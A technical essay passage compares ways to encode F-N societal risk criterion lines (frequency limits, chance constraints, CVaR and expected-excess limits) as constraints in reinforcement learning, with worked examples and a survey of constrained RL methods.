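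Krook and colleagues propose starting from the permitted probability instead. Engineers first prove mathematically that the car hits nobody as long as its sensors, planner and brakes meet their specifications. They then divide the permitted probability among failures of the three components. If a failure could lead to an impact at any speed, the strictest row of the table applies.

The encounter rate and sensor reliability are uncertain, especially for a new system. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2022) bases the safe speed on statistical confidence limits for both. As field data accumulate, the car can drive faster while the safety claim still holds.

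Limits on different kinds of accident can also conflict. Braking hard for a pedestrian may cause a rear-end collision. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues found that how hard the car brakes affects the highest speed at which it can meet the norm, and that a car with nobody behind it may brake harder. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) simulated the same two kinds of collision and found safety benefits from using limits at several injury levels. This supports using more than one limit, although the levels measure injury severity, not the number of people killed.

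A single simulation run can sometimes cover several cumulative levels. In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) estimated the probabilities of serious-or-worse and critical-or-worse injuries in one run. Their method repeatedly selects the scenarios closest to a severe crash and generates variations of them. They tested it on a cruise control system with a sensing range of only 30 metres, in scenarios where other cars cut in. A run needed about 96,000 simulations on average, compared with 193 million for ordinary random sampling. The method overestimated the probability of serious injuries about threefold and critical injuries about fourfold. These errors are about as large as the gap error from doubling levels at a slope of minus two, though they make the system look more dangerous than it is.

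Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren note that engineers have yet to extend precautionary safety to every relevant kind of accident or show that it works for a complete driving system. Their *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification* adds that a car's own decisions may change how often it meets dangerous events. An encounter rate measured with one version of the software may therefore be wrong for the next. Training in a simulator avoids part of this problem because each new policy produces its own encounters, but the simulated pedestrians and drivers still have to react to the car as real ones would.

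## Frequency limits, chance constraints and CVaR limits compared

After listing accident sizes n₁ to n_K and the line's value at each, the designer still has to choose what to measure during training. Frequency limits use the number of large accidents, chance constraints use the number of episodes that end badly, and CVaR limits use the average number of deaths in the worst episodes. The same policy can satisfy one of these limits and violate another. An episode here is one year of operation, so yearly frequencies need no conversion.

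### Frequency limits

The counters from the previous section can serve as K separate costs. Cost k is 1 when an accident's death toll first reaches n_k and 0 otherwise, so its expected total over a year is F(n_k). The training problem is then

maximise the expected reward, subject to (expected total of cost k) ≤ C(n_k) for k = 1, …, K

This is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process with K expected-cost budgets. The budget on average deaths was inadequate because it was a single budget. Using expectations is not a problem here, since the expected total of a cost that is always 0 or 1 is a frequency.

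Researchers already use costs like this, mostly for a single kind of failure. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) caps the probability that a system ever enters an unsafe region. It adds a binary variable to the state to record whether the system has entered that region, so only the first visit incurs a cost and the expected cost equals the probability of ever entering.

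*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a similar equivalence with discounting, where the limit applies to an episode that has a fixed probability of ending after each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average. A policy that is certain to cause an accident at step 500 has an expected discounted cost of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.0066, and so meets a limit of 1 per cent.

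Both constructions count at most one failure per episode. A frequency limit counts every accident, so the state includes the death toll so far for each ongoing accident instead of a binary variable. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) tracks total cost in the same way, using an extra variable that starts at zero and grows by each step's cost.

The policy can also see this toll, which creates a problem. Suppose the levels are 10 and 20 deaths, and a toxic cloud has killed ten people. The next nine deaths change no counter, so the limits give the policy no reason to lose output to prevent them. A price on expected deaths in the reward, like the one based on HSE's figures, gives it one.

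### Chance constraints on the year's total

A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad year:

P(deaths in the year ≥ n_k) ≤ p_k

Jung and colleagues train under this kind of constraint by rewriting it as a limit on a quantile, or VaR. Limiting the probability of n_k or more deaths to p_k admits exactly the same policies as limiting VaR at p_k to n_k − 1. Deaths are whole numbers, so "n_k or more" means "more than n_k − 1". VaR at p_k is the smallest number that total deaths exceed with probability at most p_k. If the probability of exceeding n_k − 1 is at most p_k, then VaR is at most n_k − 1. Conversely, if VaR is at most n_k − 1, the total exceeds n_k − 1 no more often than it exceeds VaR, so it does so with probability at most p_k.

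A chance constraint can also be expressed as a limit on an expected cost. The designer includes the year's running total in the state and assigns a cost of 1 at the end of any year in which the total has reached n_k. The constraint therefore limits the frequency of bad years, not of large accidents. Like any limit on yearly totals, it treats small accidents in the same year as one large accident and counts several large accidents in the same year only once.

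A single chance constraint set at 100 deaths also doesn't distinguish 100 deaths from 10,000. The Dutch line limits the probability of 100 or more deaths to 10⁻⁷ a year. A plant whose only accident kills 100 people once in ten million years just meets this limit, and so does a plant whose only accident kills 10,000 people equally often. If the Dutch line extended to 10,000 deaths, it would allow the larger accident only once in 100 billion years.

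*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends VaR for problems with a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. A designer who cares how bad the failure is can add chance constraints at higher death tolls. The constraints then cover several death tolls, as an F-N line does, but they apply to total deaths in a year rather than deaths in a single accident.

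Another weakness remains even with several levels. If a disaster in January takes the total past the highest level, later accidents that year don't count toward any of the limits. Under frequency limits, a second accident counts as much as the first.

### CVaR limits

A CVaR limit requires the worst fraction p_k of years to average no more than n_k deaths. Since CVaR is never smaller than VaR, keeping it below n_k also guarantees the chance constraint. (If CVaR is exactly n_k, there is one exception: a policy that has n_k deaths in more than p_k of years and never has more.)

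A policy that meets a chance constraint may still break a CVaR limit, because a chance constraint doesn't limit how large the losses are in bad years. Jung and colleagues think the choice depends on the user, since an insurer setting a premium wants to know the average loss in bad cases, while a maker of self-driving cars wants to guarantee that the probability of an accident stays below a limit.

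Chow and colleagues compute CVaR with a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR at p = the smallest value, over all thresholds ν, of ν + (expected excess over ν)/p

Expected excess over ν is the average amount by which the total exceeds ν, counting zero when it does not. In the earlier example of 100 simulated years, three years had 5 deaths, one had 50, and the others had at most 1. With ν = 1, the excesses are 4, 4, 4 and 49, which average 0.61 over the 100 years. Dividing by 0.05 and adding 1 gives 13.2, the same CVaR as before. Thresholds of 0 and 5 give 14.2 and 14, so neither yields the CVaR.

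With ν fixed, the formula contains only one expectation, so a CVaR limit becomes an ordinary expected-cost budget. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) use this in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* to impose several CVaR limits at once, but the limits apply to the outcomes of single steps, not to episode totals.

Because the threshold is free, choosing at random between two policies that each meet a CVaR limit can break the limit. Suppose the worst 5 per cent of years may average at most ten deaths. One policy causes ten deaths every year, and another causes 200 deaths in one year out of 400. Both have a CVaR of exactly 10. If an operator tosses a coin each January to choose between them, the worst 5 per cent of years average 14.75 deaths. This can't happen with frequency limits, because the frequencies of a mixture are averages of the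 frequencies of its parts. The difference matters because the best policy in a constrained Markov decision process may have to choose at random.

The state must include accumulated cost here too. *Saute RL* (2022) credits Bäuerle and Ott with showing that a policy that minimises CVaR must depend on the cost accumulated so far, but notes that they did not treat CVaR as a limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds accumulated cost to the state and obtains several risk-averse formulations from the same augmented state by changing the penalty for violations.

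### How much stricter CVaR is on a criterion line

For a policy whose F-N curve lies exactly on the line C/n^α, the gap between VaR and CVaR has a simple form. Large accidents are so rare that a year with one almost never has a second, provided they don't cluster, so the year's total is practically the toll of one accident. If death tolls are treated as continuous, the expected excess over n is the area under the curve to the right of n:

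∫ C/x^α dx from n to infinity = C/((α − 1)·n^(α−1))

Dividing the expected deaths in excess of n by the frequency C/n^α gives the average excess among accidents that pass n, which is n/(α − 1). Those accidents therefore kill n + n/(α − 1) = αn/(α − 1) people on average. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) gives the same rule for any power-law tail, with the average above a threshold equal to a fixed multiple of that threshold. For a slope of −2 (α = 2), the multiple is 2, so CVaR is twice VaR.

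A CVaR limit of 100 deaths at a probability of 10⁻⁷ would therefore reject a policy that lies exactly on the Dutch line, because its worst 10⁻⁷ of years average 200 deaths. A policy whose F-N curve has the same slope passes only if its worst 10⁻⁷ of years begin at 50 deaths instead of 100. Accidents with 100 or more deaths then have a frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, a quarter of what the line allows.

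*Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives the general form of this factor. The *buffered probability of exceedance* is the share of worst cases whose average equals a given threshold. For a power-law tail, it is (α/(α − 1))^α times the ordinary probability of exceeding that threshold.

| Slope of the line | CVaR divided by VaR | Buffered probability divided by ordinary probability |
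|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| −2 | 2 | 4 |
| −1.5 | 3 | 5.2 |
| −1.1 | 11 | 14 |
| −1 | infinite | no finite value |

Engineers sometimes want this extra strictness. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) lists reasons for designing structures with a buffered failure probability: it contains more information about the tail, standard optimisation methods apply to it directly, and the usual approximations to the ordinary probability can overlook serious risks.

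A designer who finds it excessive could, for a slope of minus two, set the CVaR limit at 2n_k, which admits the policy on the line. But this guarantees only that accidents with 2n_k or more deaths are no more frequent than C(n_k), which is four times the criterion's limit of C(2n_k). The designer therefore has to accept a factor of four, either as a stricter limit or as a weaker guarantee.

A CVaR limit is a poor way to encode the British line, which has a slope of minus one. Without a cut-off, the area under the line to the right of n is infinite, so CVaR is also infinite and a policy on the line fails every CVaR limit. A cut-off makes the area finite, but CVaR then depends largely on where the cut-off is. Accidents with ten or more deaths average 56 deaths if the line stops at 1,000, and 79 if it stops at 10,000.

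### The line as a benchmark plant

The criterion line can be treated as the F-N curve of a benchmark plant. A policy complies if, at every n, its accidents with n or more deaths are no more frequent than the benchmark's. Statisticians call this comparison *first-order stochastic dominance*. In *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, Dai, Xue and colleagues (2023) say that X dominates Y if X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any threshold. Their X is typically an investment return, so the dominant option is preferable. With deaths, larger values are worse, so the benchmark must dominate the policy.

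The definition compares probabilities, so the criterion line's frequencies have to be converted. The simulator can record each accident's full death toll in the time step when it ends, and zero deaths in all other steps. The share of steps with n or more deaths is then F(n) divided by the number of steps in a year. Dividing C(n) by the same number gives the benchmark's probability of n or more deaths.

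First-order dominance holds exactly when the policy's expected harm is no higher than the benchmark's for every harm measure h(n) that never falls as the death toll n rises. Expected deaths, HSE's Risk Integral and squared deaths are all measures of this kind. A policy that stays under the full line therefore also meets any single budget that a designer calculates from the benchmark plant, whatever the exponent.

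This condition is hard to use in most applications. Dai and colleagues explain that the standard method needs binary variables, whose number grows with the square of the number of possible outcomes. A constrained Markov decision process avoids this difficulty in principle, because each frequency limit is an expected cost, and expected costs are linear in the share of time that the policy spends on each combination of state and action.

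*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies first-order dominance to language models, with an existing model as the benchmark. It replaces the exact condition with a score that adds up how much less harmful the new model is at each quantile, ignoring quantiles at which it is more harmful. Suppose the old model causes harm of 1 in a tenth of its responses, the new one causes harm of 100 in one response out of 10,000, and all other responses are harmless. The new model scores 0.0999 out of a possible 0.1, although its worst responses are a hundred times as harmful. Chittepu and colleagues note that the score does not by itself certify dominance. An encoding of a criterion line has to check each fatality level separately, because such a sum would ignore a breach at 1,000 deaths.

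### Limits on expected excess

There is a weaker way to compare a policy with the benchmark. Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, limit the expected excess at every threshold t:

(policy's expected excess over t) ≤ (benchmark's expected excess over t)

This is the *increasing convex order*. It requires the policy's expected harm to be no higher than the benchmark's for every measure of harm that rises with the death toll and is convex, meaning that each further death adds at least as much harm as the one before. At t = 0, it limits expected deaths. It also limits CVaR at every probability level, because CVaR is a minimum of terms that rise with expected excess.

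These limits don't keep a policy under the line, but they keep it close. To see how close, take any threshold t below n. Accidents that kill n or more people exceed t by at least n − t, so they contribute at least (n − t)·F(n) to the policy's expected excess over t. The benchmark's excess is the area calculated above, and therefore

(n − t)·F(n) ≤ C/((α − 1)·t^(α−1))

This holds for every t, so the designer may choose the one that gives the strongest bound on F(n). That is t = n(α − 1)/α, and substituting it gives

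F(n) ≤ (α/(α − 1))^α × C/n^α

For a slope of minus two, the best threshold is n/2. The benchmark's expected excess over n/2 is 2C/n, and dividing by n/2 gives 4C/n², which is four times the line's value at n.

The factor is the same as in the table, and for the same reason. Under the convex order, each point on the benchmark's tail can move out as far as the average of everything beyond it, which at this slope is twice the original death toll. Doubling every death toll on the line C/n² gives the line 4C/n². *Stochastic order characterization of uniform integrability and tightness* (2011) constructs this larger benchmark for general distributions.

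Fresen (2022), in *Optimal tail comparison under convex majorization*, attributes the bound to Kemperman and shows that a policy can reach it. For example, if accidents follow the Dutch line, extended without a cut-off, a policy could replace every accident that kills more than 50 people with one that kills exactly 100. The original accidents average 100 deaths, so expected deaths wouldn't change, and the expected excess wouldn't rise at any threshold. But accidents with 100 or more deaths would then happen 4 × 10⁻⁷ times a year, four times as often as the line allows.

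Whether an authority should object to the altered policy depends on why it chose a steep slope. The policy has the same average as the benchmark and less spread, and none of its accidents kills more than 100 people. Someone who is catastrophe-averse in Rheinberger and Treich's sense would prefer it, and for them the convex order is arguably a better encoding than the line. But an authority that treats the frequency at 100 deaths as a limit in its own right, perhaps because the local hospitals can't cope with more, would see a fourfold breach.

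Haskell and Jain require a benchmark with a largest possible accident, so the line must have a cut-off. The benchmark has no excess over its largest accident, so the constraint at that last threshold is a hard limit that prohibits the policy from having any excess there either. With a slope of minus one and a cut-off at 1,000 deaths, the same comparison of excesses keeps F(100) within about 4.9 times the line.

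If the benchmark can have only a finite number of death tolls, the expected excess needs to be checked only at those tolls. Between two neighbouring tolls, the benchmark's excess is a straight line and the policy's is a convex curve, so if the curve is below the line at both tolls, it is also below it in between. Approximating a smooth criterion line this way loosens the bound only slightly. If each threshold is double the one before and the slope is minus two, the benchmark's excess is at most 12.5 per cent too high, which raises the factor of four to 4.5. However, the thresholds have to start at half the smallest accident size of interest. If they start at ten, the bound for accidents with 11 or more deaths is about 12 times the criterion line.

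Expected-excess limits have one practical advantage over frequency limits. Constrained training gives each limit a weight, called a multiplier. Haskell and Jain show that under their limits the multipliers combine into a utility function, which for deaths becomes a convex penalty on each accident. Past the lowest threshold in use, every further death raises the penalty. Under frequency limits the penalty rises in steps, so the eleventh to nineteenth deaths in the toxic cloud add nothing to it.

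### Which form to use

Frequency limits are the natural default because they encode the line directly and work with a slope of minus one. The other forms are most useful as additions. For example, one limit on expected excess above the top level favors policies that keep their very largest accidents small, which the top frequency limit does not.

| Form | What it guarantees | Main weakness | When to use it |
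|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency limits at several sizes | The F-N curve is under the line at those sizes | Deaths between two levels cost nothing | The authority's rule is an F-N line |
| Chance constraint on the year's deaths | Years with n_k or more deaths are rare enough | Ignores how far a year exceeds n_k, and adds separate accidents together | One clearly defined failure ends the episode |
| CVaR limit at n_k | The chance constraint, and a cap on the average bad year | Four times too strict at slope −2, and unusable at slope −1 without a cut-off | The average size of the worst losses matters, as it does to an insurer |
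| Expected-excess limits at all thresholds | The F-N curve is within four times the line at slope −2 | Can exceed the line, and needs a cut-off | The authority is catastrophe-averse and accepts more medium-sized accidents in exchange for fewer very large ones |

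## Training a policy under several tail limits

Once a criterion line is encoded as a list of frequency limits, training has to find the policy that earns the most without exceeding any of them. For a plant with only three operating modes, this problem can be solved by hand. Suppose the authority uses the Dutch line, 10⁻³/n², and the designer encodes it at two levels. Accidents with 10 or more deaths may happen at most 10⁻⁵ times a year, and accidents with 100 or more deaths at most 10⁻⁷ times. The policy decides how much of the year the plant spends in each mode.

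| Mode | Reward per year | Accidents per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵, each with 10 deaths | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| B | 12 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, each with 100 deaths | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Slow | 0 | none | 0 |

Modes A and B cause the same expected number of deaths, so a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year allows the plant to run in either mode all year. The policy with the highest reward runs it in mode B all year. Accidents with 100 deaths are then 20 times as frequent as the criterion line allows.

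To apply the two frequency limits instead, let a and b be the shares of the year in modes A and B:

maximise 10a + 12b, subject to

(2 × 10⁻⁵)a + (2 × 10⁻⁶)b ≤ 10⁻⁵

(2 × 10⁻⁶)b ≤ 10⁻⁷

Mode B counts toward both limits because an accident with 100 deaths also has 10 or more. The limit at 100 deaths caps b, the share of time in mode B, at 0.05. At that share, mode B takes up 10⁻⁷ of the 10⁻⁵ allowed at 10 deaths, and the remaining 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ allows a share of 0.495 for mode A. The best policy therefore runs the plant in mode A for about 181 days a year, in mode B for 18 and slowly for 166, and earns 5.55.

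The table compares training under several tail limits with training under a single budget. By Markov's inequality, a budget on average deaths can be at most 10⁻⁵ if it is to guarantee both limits, while a budget on average squared deaths can be as high as 10⁻³.

| Constraint | Best policy | Reward | F(10) ÷ limit | F(100) ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴ | B all year | 12 | 0.2 | 20 |
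| Expected deaths ≤ 10⁻⁵ | B for 5% of the year | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Expected squared deaths ≤ 10⁻³ | A for half the year | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Two frequency limits | A for 49.5%, B for 5% | 5.55 | 1 | 1 |

Under the tight budget on average deaths, the policy gives up almost 90 per cent of the reward that the line permits and still runs the plant in the mode with the larger accidents. It does far better under the budget on squared deaths. Separate limits yield only 11 per cent more reward than that budget in this plant, because they allow nearly as much of mode A and a little of mode B.

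### What the multipliers cost an accident

Each limit has a multiplier, which is the extra reward gained by raising that limit by one unit. These multipliers set the penalty for accidents. The best policy spends part of the year in slow mode, which earns no reward and causes no accidents. At the correct multipliers, the rewards of modes A and B must therefore exactly equal their accident penalties. If mode A's reward exceeded its penalty, the policy would use it more, and if the reward fell short, the policy would not use it at all.

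A year in mode A earns 10 and causes 2 × 10⁻⁵ accidents, so the penalty for an accident with 10 deaths must be 10 ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 500,000. This is the multiplier of the limit at 10 deaths. By the same reasoning, the penalty for an accident with 100 deaths must be 12 ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁶) = 6 million. Such an accident counts once toward both limits, so the multiplier of the limit at 100 deaths is 6 million − 500,000 = 5.5 million.

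A regulator who finds every point on a line of slope minus two equally tolerable treats an accident that kills 100 people as 100 times as bad as one that kills 10. Here, however, the penalty for the larger accident is only 12 times the penalty for the smaller one, because the penalties depend on the reward that each limit rules out. If mode B earned 20 instead of 12, the ratio would be 20. If it earned 8, the ratio would be 8, and the penalty per death would be lower for the larger accident. If it earned less than 1, the policy would never use it, and the limit at 100 deaths would have a multiplier of zero.

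A designer can't get the same result by fixing the penalties in advance. At a penalty of 490,000 per ten-death accident, mode A yields a small net gain, so the policy uses it all year and exceeds the limit at 10 deaths by a factor of two. At 510,000, mode A yields a small net loss, so the policy never uses it. No fixed penalty reliably makes the policy use mode A for the 49.5 per cent of the year that the line permits.

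Multipliers also show what a line costs. If one unit of reward is £1,000, the price per death is £50 million in mode A and £60 million in mode B, about three times the maximum HSE's withdrawn guidance would have suggested. If one unit is £1 million, the prices are £50 billion and £60 billion. An authority may still want the line at such prices, but it can also see which limit affects the reward more. Raising the limit by a tenth would add 0.5 to the reward at 10 deaths and 0.055 at 100 deaths.

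### The same problem with many states

A real plant has many states, and its actions affect which states come next. The problem remains a linear programme, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the shares of time x(s,a) that the plant spends in state s while the policy takes action a, which mathematicians call an *occupation measure*:

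maximise Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a), subject to

- Σ x(s,a) = 1
- for every state s′, the share of time in s′ equals Σ x(s,a)·P(s′|s,a)
- for every level k, T·Σ x(s,a)·q_k(s,a) ≤ C(n_k)

Here r is the reward per step, P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′, T is the number of steps in a year, and q_k is the expected number of accidents whose toll reaches n_k in that step. The second condition requires the plant to enter each state as often as it leaves it. Once a computer has found the shares, the policy in state s takes action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the total share of time in s.

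Haskell and Jain prove that, under some technical conditions, a policy based only on the current state can do as well as one that uses the plant's whole history. The policy also needs very little randomness. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Here, that means the number of non-zero unknowns exceeds the number of states in use by at most K, the number of frequency limits. With seven limits, the policy has to choose at random in at most seven states.

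The problem becomes large because the state has to include the death toll of any accident in progress. A plant with 1,000 states, 10 actions and tolls of up to 1,000 gives about 10 million unknowns. If two accidents can be in progress at once, the number grows about a thousandfold. Designers therefore use learning when the state includes continuous quantities such as temperature and wind.

### How the multipliers form a utility function

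Every linear programme has a *dual*, a second programme whose unknowns are the multipliers. Haskell and Jain derive it for limits on expected excess. Written for deaths instead of rewards, its main condition is

r(s,a) − p(z) ≤ β + h(s) − Σ h(s′)·P(s′|s,a)

where z is the number of deaths in an accident that ends in this step, and p(z) is the penalty for it. The number h(s) measures how valuable it is to be in state s, and β is an upper bound on the average reward after penalties. The dual looks for the penalty function that makes β plus the benchmark plant's average penalty as small as possible. Haskell and Jain prove that this minimum equals the highest reward possible under the limits.

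The penalty function is a sum with one term per threshold, each a multiplier times the number of deaths above that threshold, so the penalty rises more steeply as deaths increase. The dual adds the negative of this penalty to the reward as a utility function.

For the three-mode plant, a benchmark that touches the line at both levels has 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year with 10 deaths and 10⁻⁷ with 100. If the policy's expected excesses over zero and over 10 deaths are limited to the benchmark's, the best policy is the same as before, and the multipliers are 50,000 and about 11,100. The penalty is therefore 50,000 for each of the first ten deaths in an accident and about 61,100 for each further death.

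| Deaths in the accident | Price under frequency limits | Price under expected-excess limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 500,000 | 2.9 million |
| 100 | 6 million | 6 million |

The penalties agree at the two levels and differ between them. The dual's bound also equals the best policy's reward of 5.55. All three modes have zero reward after penalties, so β is zero, and the benchmark's average penalty is 4.95 + 0.6 = 5.55.

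Haskell and Jain point out that choosing one utility function for a risk-averse decision-maker takes a lot of information about that person. With their method, the authority only has to supply a benchmark, and the optimisation finds the function.

### Learning the prices by trial and error

When the linear programme is too large to solve, training can search for the policy and the multipliers together. Each round has three steps:

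1. Improve the policy for the reward minus the current price of its accidents.
2. Estimate F(n_k) for the new policy at every level.
3. Raise the multiplier of each limit that the policy breaks and lower the others, but never below zero.

The limits need rescaling first. In mode B, the frequency at 100 deaths exceeds its limit by only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, while the multiplier has to reach 5.5 million. If each round added the excess to the multiplier, this would take about three trillion rounds. A larger step size would help at that level but could be far too large at another. Dividing each frequency by its own limit solves this:

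m_k ← the larger of 0 and m_k + η·(F(n_k)/C(n_k) − 1)

The step size η is now the same for every level, and m_k is the original multiplier times C(n_k). In the three-mode plant, rescaling changes the multipliers from 500,000 and 5.5 million to 5 and 0.55.

Suppose that η = 0.1, both multipliers start at zero, and each round finds the best mode exactly. Accidents carry no penalty in round 1, so the policy chooses mode B. Its frequency at 100 deaths is 20 times the limit, which raises that multiplier by 1.9, and the penalty on mode B now outweighs its benefit. The policy switches to mode A, and the multiplier at 10 deaths rises by 0.1 a round while the one at 100 deaths falls by the same amount. In round 19, mode B is the best choice again. After about fifty rounds, the penalty on mode A is large enough that the policy starts to alternate between mode A and the slow mode. Over a long run, the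 policy chooses mode A in 49.5 per cent of rounds, mode B in 5 per cent and the slow mode in the rest, which are exactly the shares in the best policy.

However, no single round produces that policy. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest version gets mode A, mode B or the slow mode, and two of these exceed the criterion line. The designer can instead save the versions from many rounds and draw one at random at the start of each day. Frequencies average across the mixture, so the plant complies over time. Drawing one version and keeping it permanently does not produce this averaging.

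Lee and colleagues' algorithm, which limits CVaR, returns a policy drawn at random from all the rounds of training. Its convergence guarantee concerns the training process, so a designer would still have to check the particular policy drawn.

The loop also needs at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin. Chow and colleagues assume this, as do Lee and colleagues, who call it Slater's condition. Here, the slow mode provides such a policy. Without one, some multipliers could keep rising as long as training continued.

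### Methods that limit episode totals

No published work seems to train a policy against an F-N criterion line. The closest methods limit the tail of some other quantity, usually the total cost of an episode. They apply directly to a criterion line only if an episode ends at its first accident.

Chow and colleagues limit either the CVaR of the episode total or the probability that the total reaches a threshold. For CVaR, their algorithm adjusts the policy, the multiplier, and the threshold ν in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula as it learns. They prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy, one that small changes cannot improve. In a test on online advertising, their policies kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target. The method handles only one limit. A designer with limits at several levels would need a multiplier for each, and also a ν for each if the limits were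 on CVaR. Jung and colleagues add that the method needs a lot of data to learn, because it collects many complete episodes before each update.

Jung and colleagues' own method limits a quantile of an episode's discounted total cost. The policy gradient theorem, the standard formula for improving a policy, doesn't apply because a quantile is not an average. They solve this by showing that the quantile equals the expected total of a modified cost. The modification depends on the policy, but they prove that a fixed one is a good approximation as long as each update changes the policy only slightly. Their policies met the target probability by the end of training.

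A frequency limit needs none of this, because F(n) is already an expectation. Jung and colleagues also estimate the tail with a Weibull distribution, which fits a criterion line badly because its tail eventually falls faster than any power of n. A Weibull tail that matches the Dutch line at 10 and 100 deaths gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 1,000 deaths, about a sixth of the line's value. If a policy's accidents followed the line, this fit would underestimate the frequency of accidents with 1,000 or more deaths by a factor of about six.

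Training under tail limits can also fail by being too cautious. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests a CVaR limit on an episode's total discounted cost in a small maze. The short path to the goal has a small chance of meeting a guard, which carries a very high cost, while the long path has a fixed cost within the limit. When the chance of meeting the guard was low enough, an existing risk-averse method took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think the method overestimated the cost of the long path and so explored too little to correct the mistake.

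The three-mode plant could have the same problem. If 1,000 simulated years in mode A happen to include one accident, the estimated frequency is 50 times too high. With a penalty of 500,000 per accident, the mode appears to lose 490 a year, so the policy avoids it and training produces no more data on it.

McCarthy and colleagues address this by training several estimators of cost and reward and exploring where they disagree, assuming a high reward and a low cost there. Their method found the long path and improved the balance between reward and cost in robot navigation and in managing a building's energy use. In a simulator, nobody gets hurt if these assumptions are wrong, but on a running plant the method would mean trying operations whose danger is still unknown.

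SteinGate, a method from Chemingui and colleagues, does not use multipliers. It compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. If the costs are close enough to that distribution, the next update increases reward. If not, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost. Before the comparison, SteinGate divides each episode's total cost by the threshold and counts anything above 1 as 1, so an episode slightly over the threshold counts the same as one at a hundred times the threshold.

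SteinGate was tested on simulated robots that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost threshold of 25 per episode. The table shows the share of episodes within the threshold during the last fifth of training, and the average reward in those episodes. CPO limits average cost, EVO fits a statistical model to the most extreme costs, and Simmer includes the remaining budget in the state.

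| Method | Point robot: within threshold | Point robot: reward | Car robot: within threshold | Car robot: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.2 | 26% | 22.9 |
| Simmer | 86% | 12.3 | 70% | 15.6 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.7 | 99.7% | 3.2 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 9.8 | 99.8% | 12.7 |

SteinGate matched EVO's compliance with about three to four times the reward. The amount of reward lost to safety depends on the task. When the point robot had to drive in circles instead, SteinGate kept 99 per cent of episodes within the threshold and earned only 2 per cent less than CPO. But if an episode represents a year, the 1 per cent of episodes over the threshold is 1,000 times the limit at the first point of the Dutch line. To encode a whole line, a designer would also need a separate test for every level and a rule for which breach to repair first.

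Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, optimise a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions, again for the discounted episode total. The mixture is an objective, not a limit, though they note that Kim and colleagues used such mixtures in constraints in 2024. Moghimi and Ku's algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for a fixed utility function and updating the function from that policy's results.

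Moghimi and Ku's utility function has the same form as Haskell and Jain's, a sum of terms that each start at a threshold. In Haskell and Jain's method, the designer fixes the thresholds and the optimisation finds the weights, whereas Moghimi and Ku fix the weights and let the thresholds move with the policy. An F-N line specifies accident sizes, so fixed thresholds suit it better.

Moghimi and Ku also explain why a designer shouldn't apply a fixed risk measure such as CVaR at every decision. The choices made in different states are then inconsistent with each other, and the resulting policy may not be the best by any single standard. Frequency limits avoid this problem once their multipliers are fixed, because an accident with a given death toll adds the same penalty whenever it happens.

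### Methods that limit single steps

If each accident's full toll falls in one step, a limit on single steps is closer to an F-N line because two accidents in the same year remain separate.

Lee and colleagues' method gives each of its single-step limits its own multiplier. When the multipliers and thresholds are fixed, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, so a designer can use any standard algorithm for that part. Lee and colleagues used the common algorithm PPO and tested the method on four robot navigation tasks against PPO trained without limits. With the limits, the robots' average cost per episode was zero in every task, compared with between 38 and 207 without them.

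The effect on reward varied by task. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 when the robot had to press buttons, from 60.2 to 39.2 when it drove in circles, and from 21.9 to 13.6 when it had to reach a goal. It rose from 0.9 to 2.4 when the robot had to push a box, which suggests that avoiding hazards also helped with that task. The averages cover only the last ten episodes, so they provide no evidence about rare accidents. Lee and colleagues also report long training runs, and the step sizes for the multipliers and thresholds needed tuning.

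Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of the single-step cost once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. They note that this measure doesn't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them, which is also true of an F-N line.

In one test, a policy decided when to replace a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it wears out. All 30 of the method's training runs ended with the best of the 32 possible fixed policies, compared with 28 or 29 runs for a rival method, depending on the cost distribution. This is weak evidence that the method can find a good policy, because the starting values already selected the best one. With three other sets of starting values, both methods found the best policy every time.

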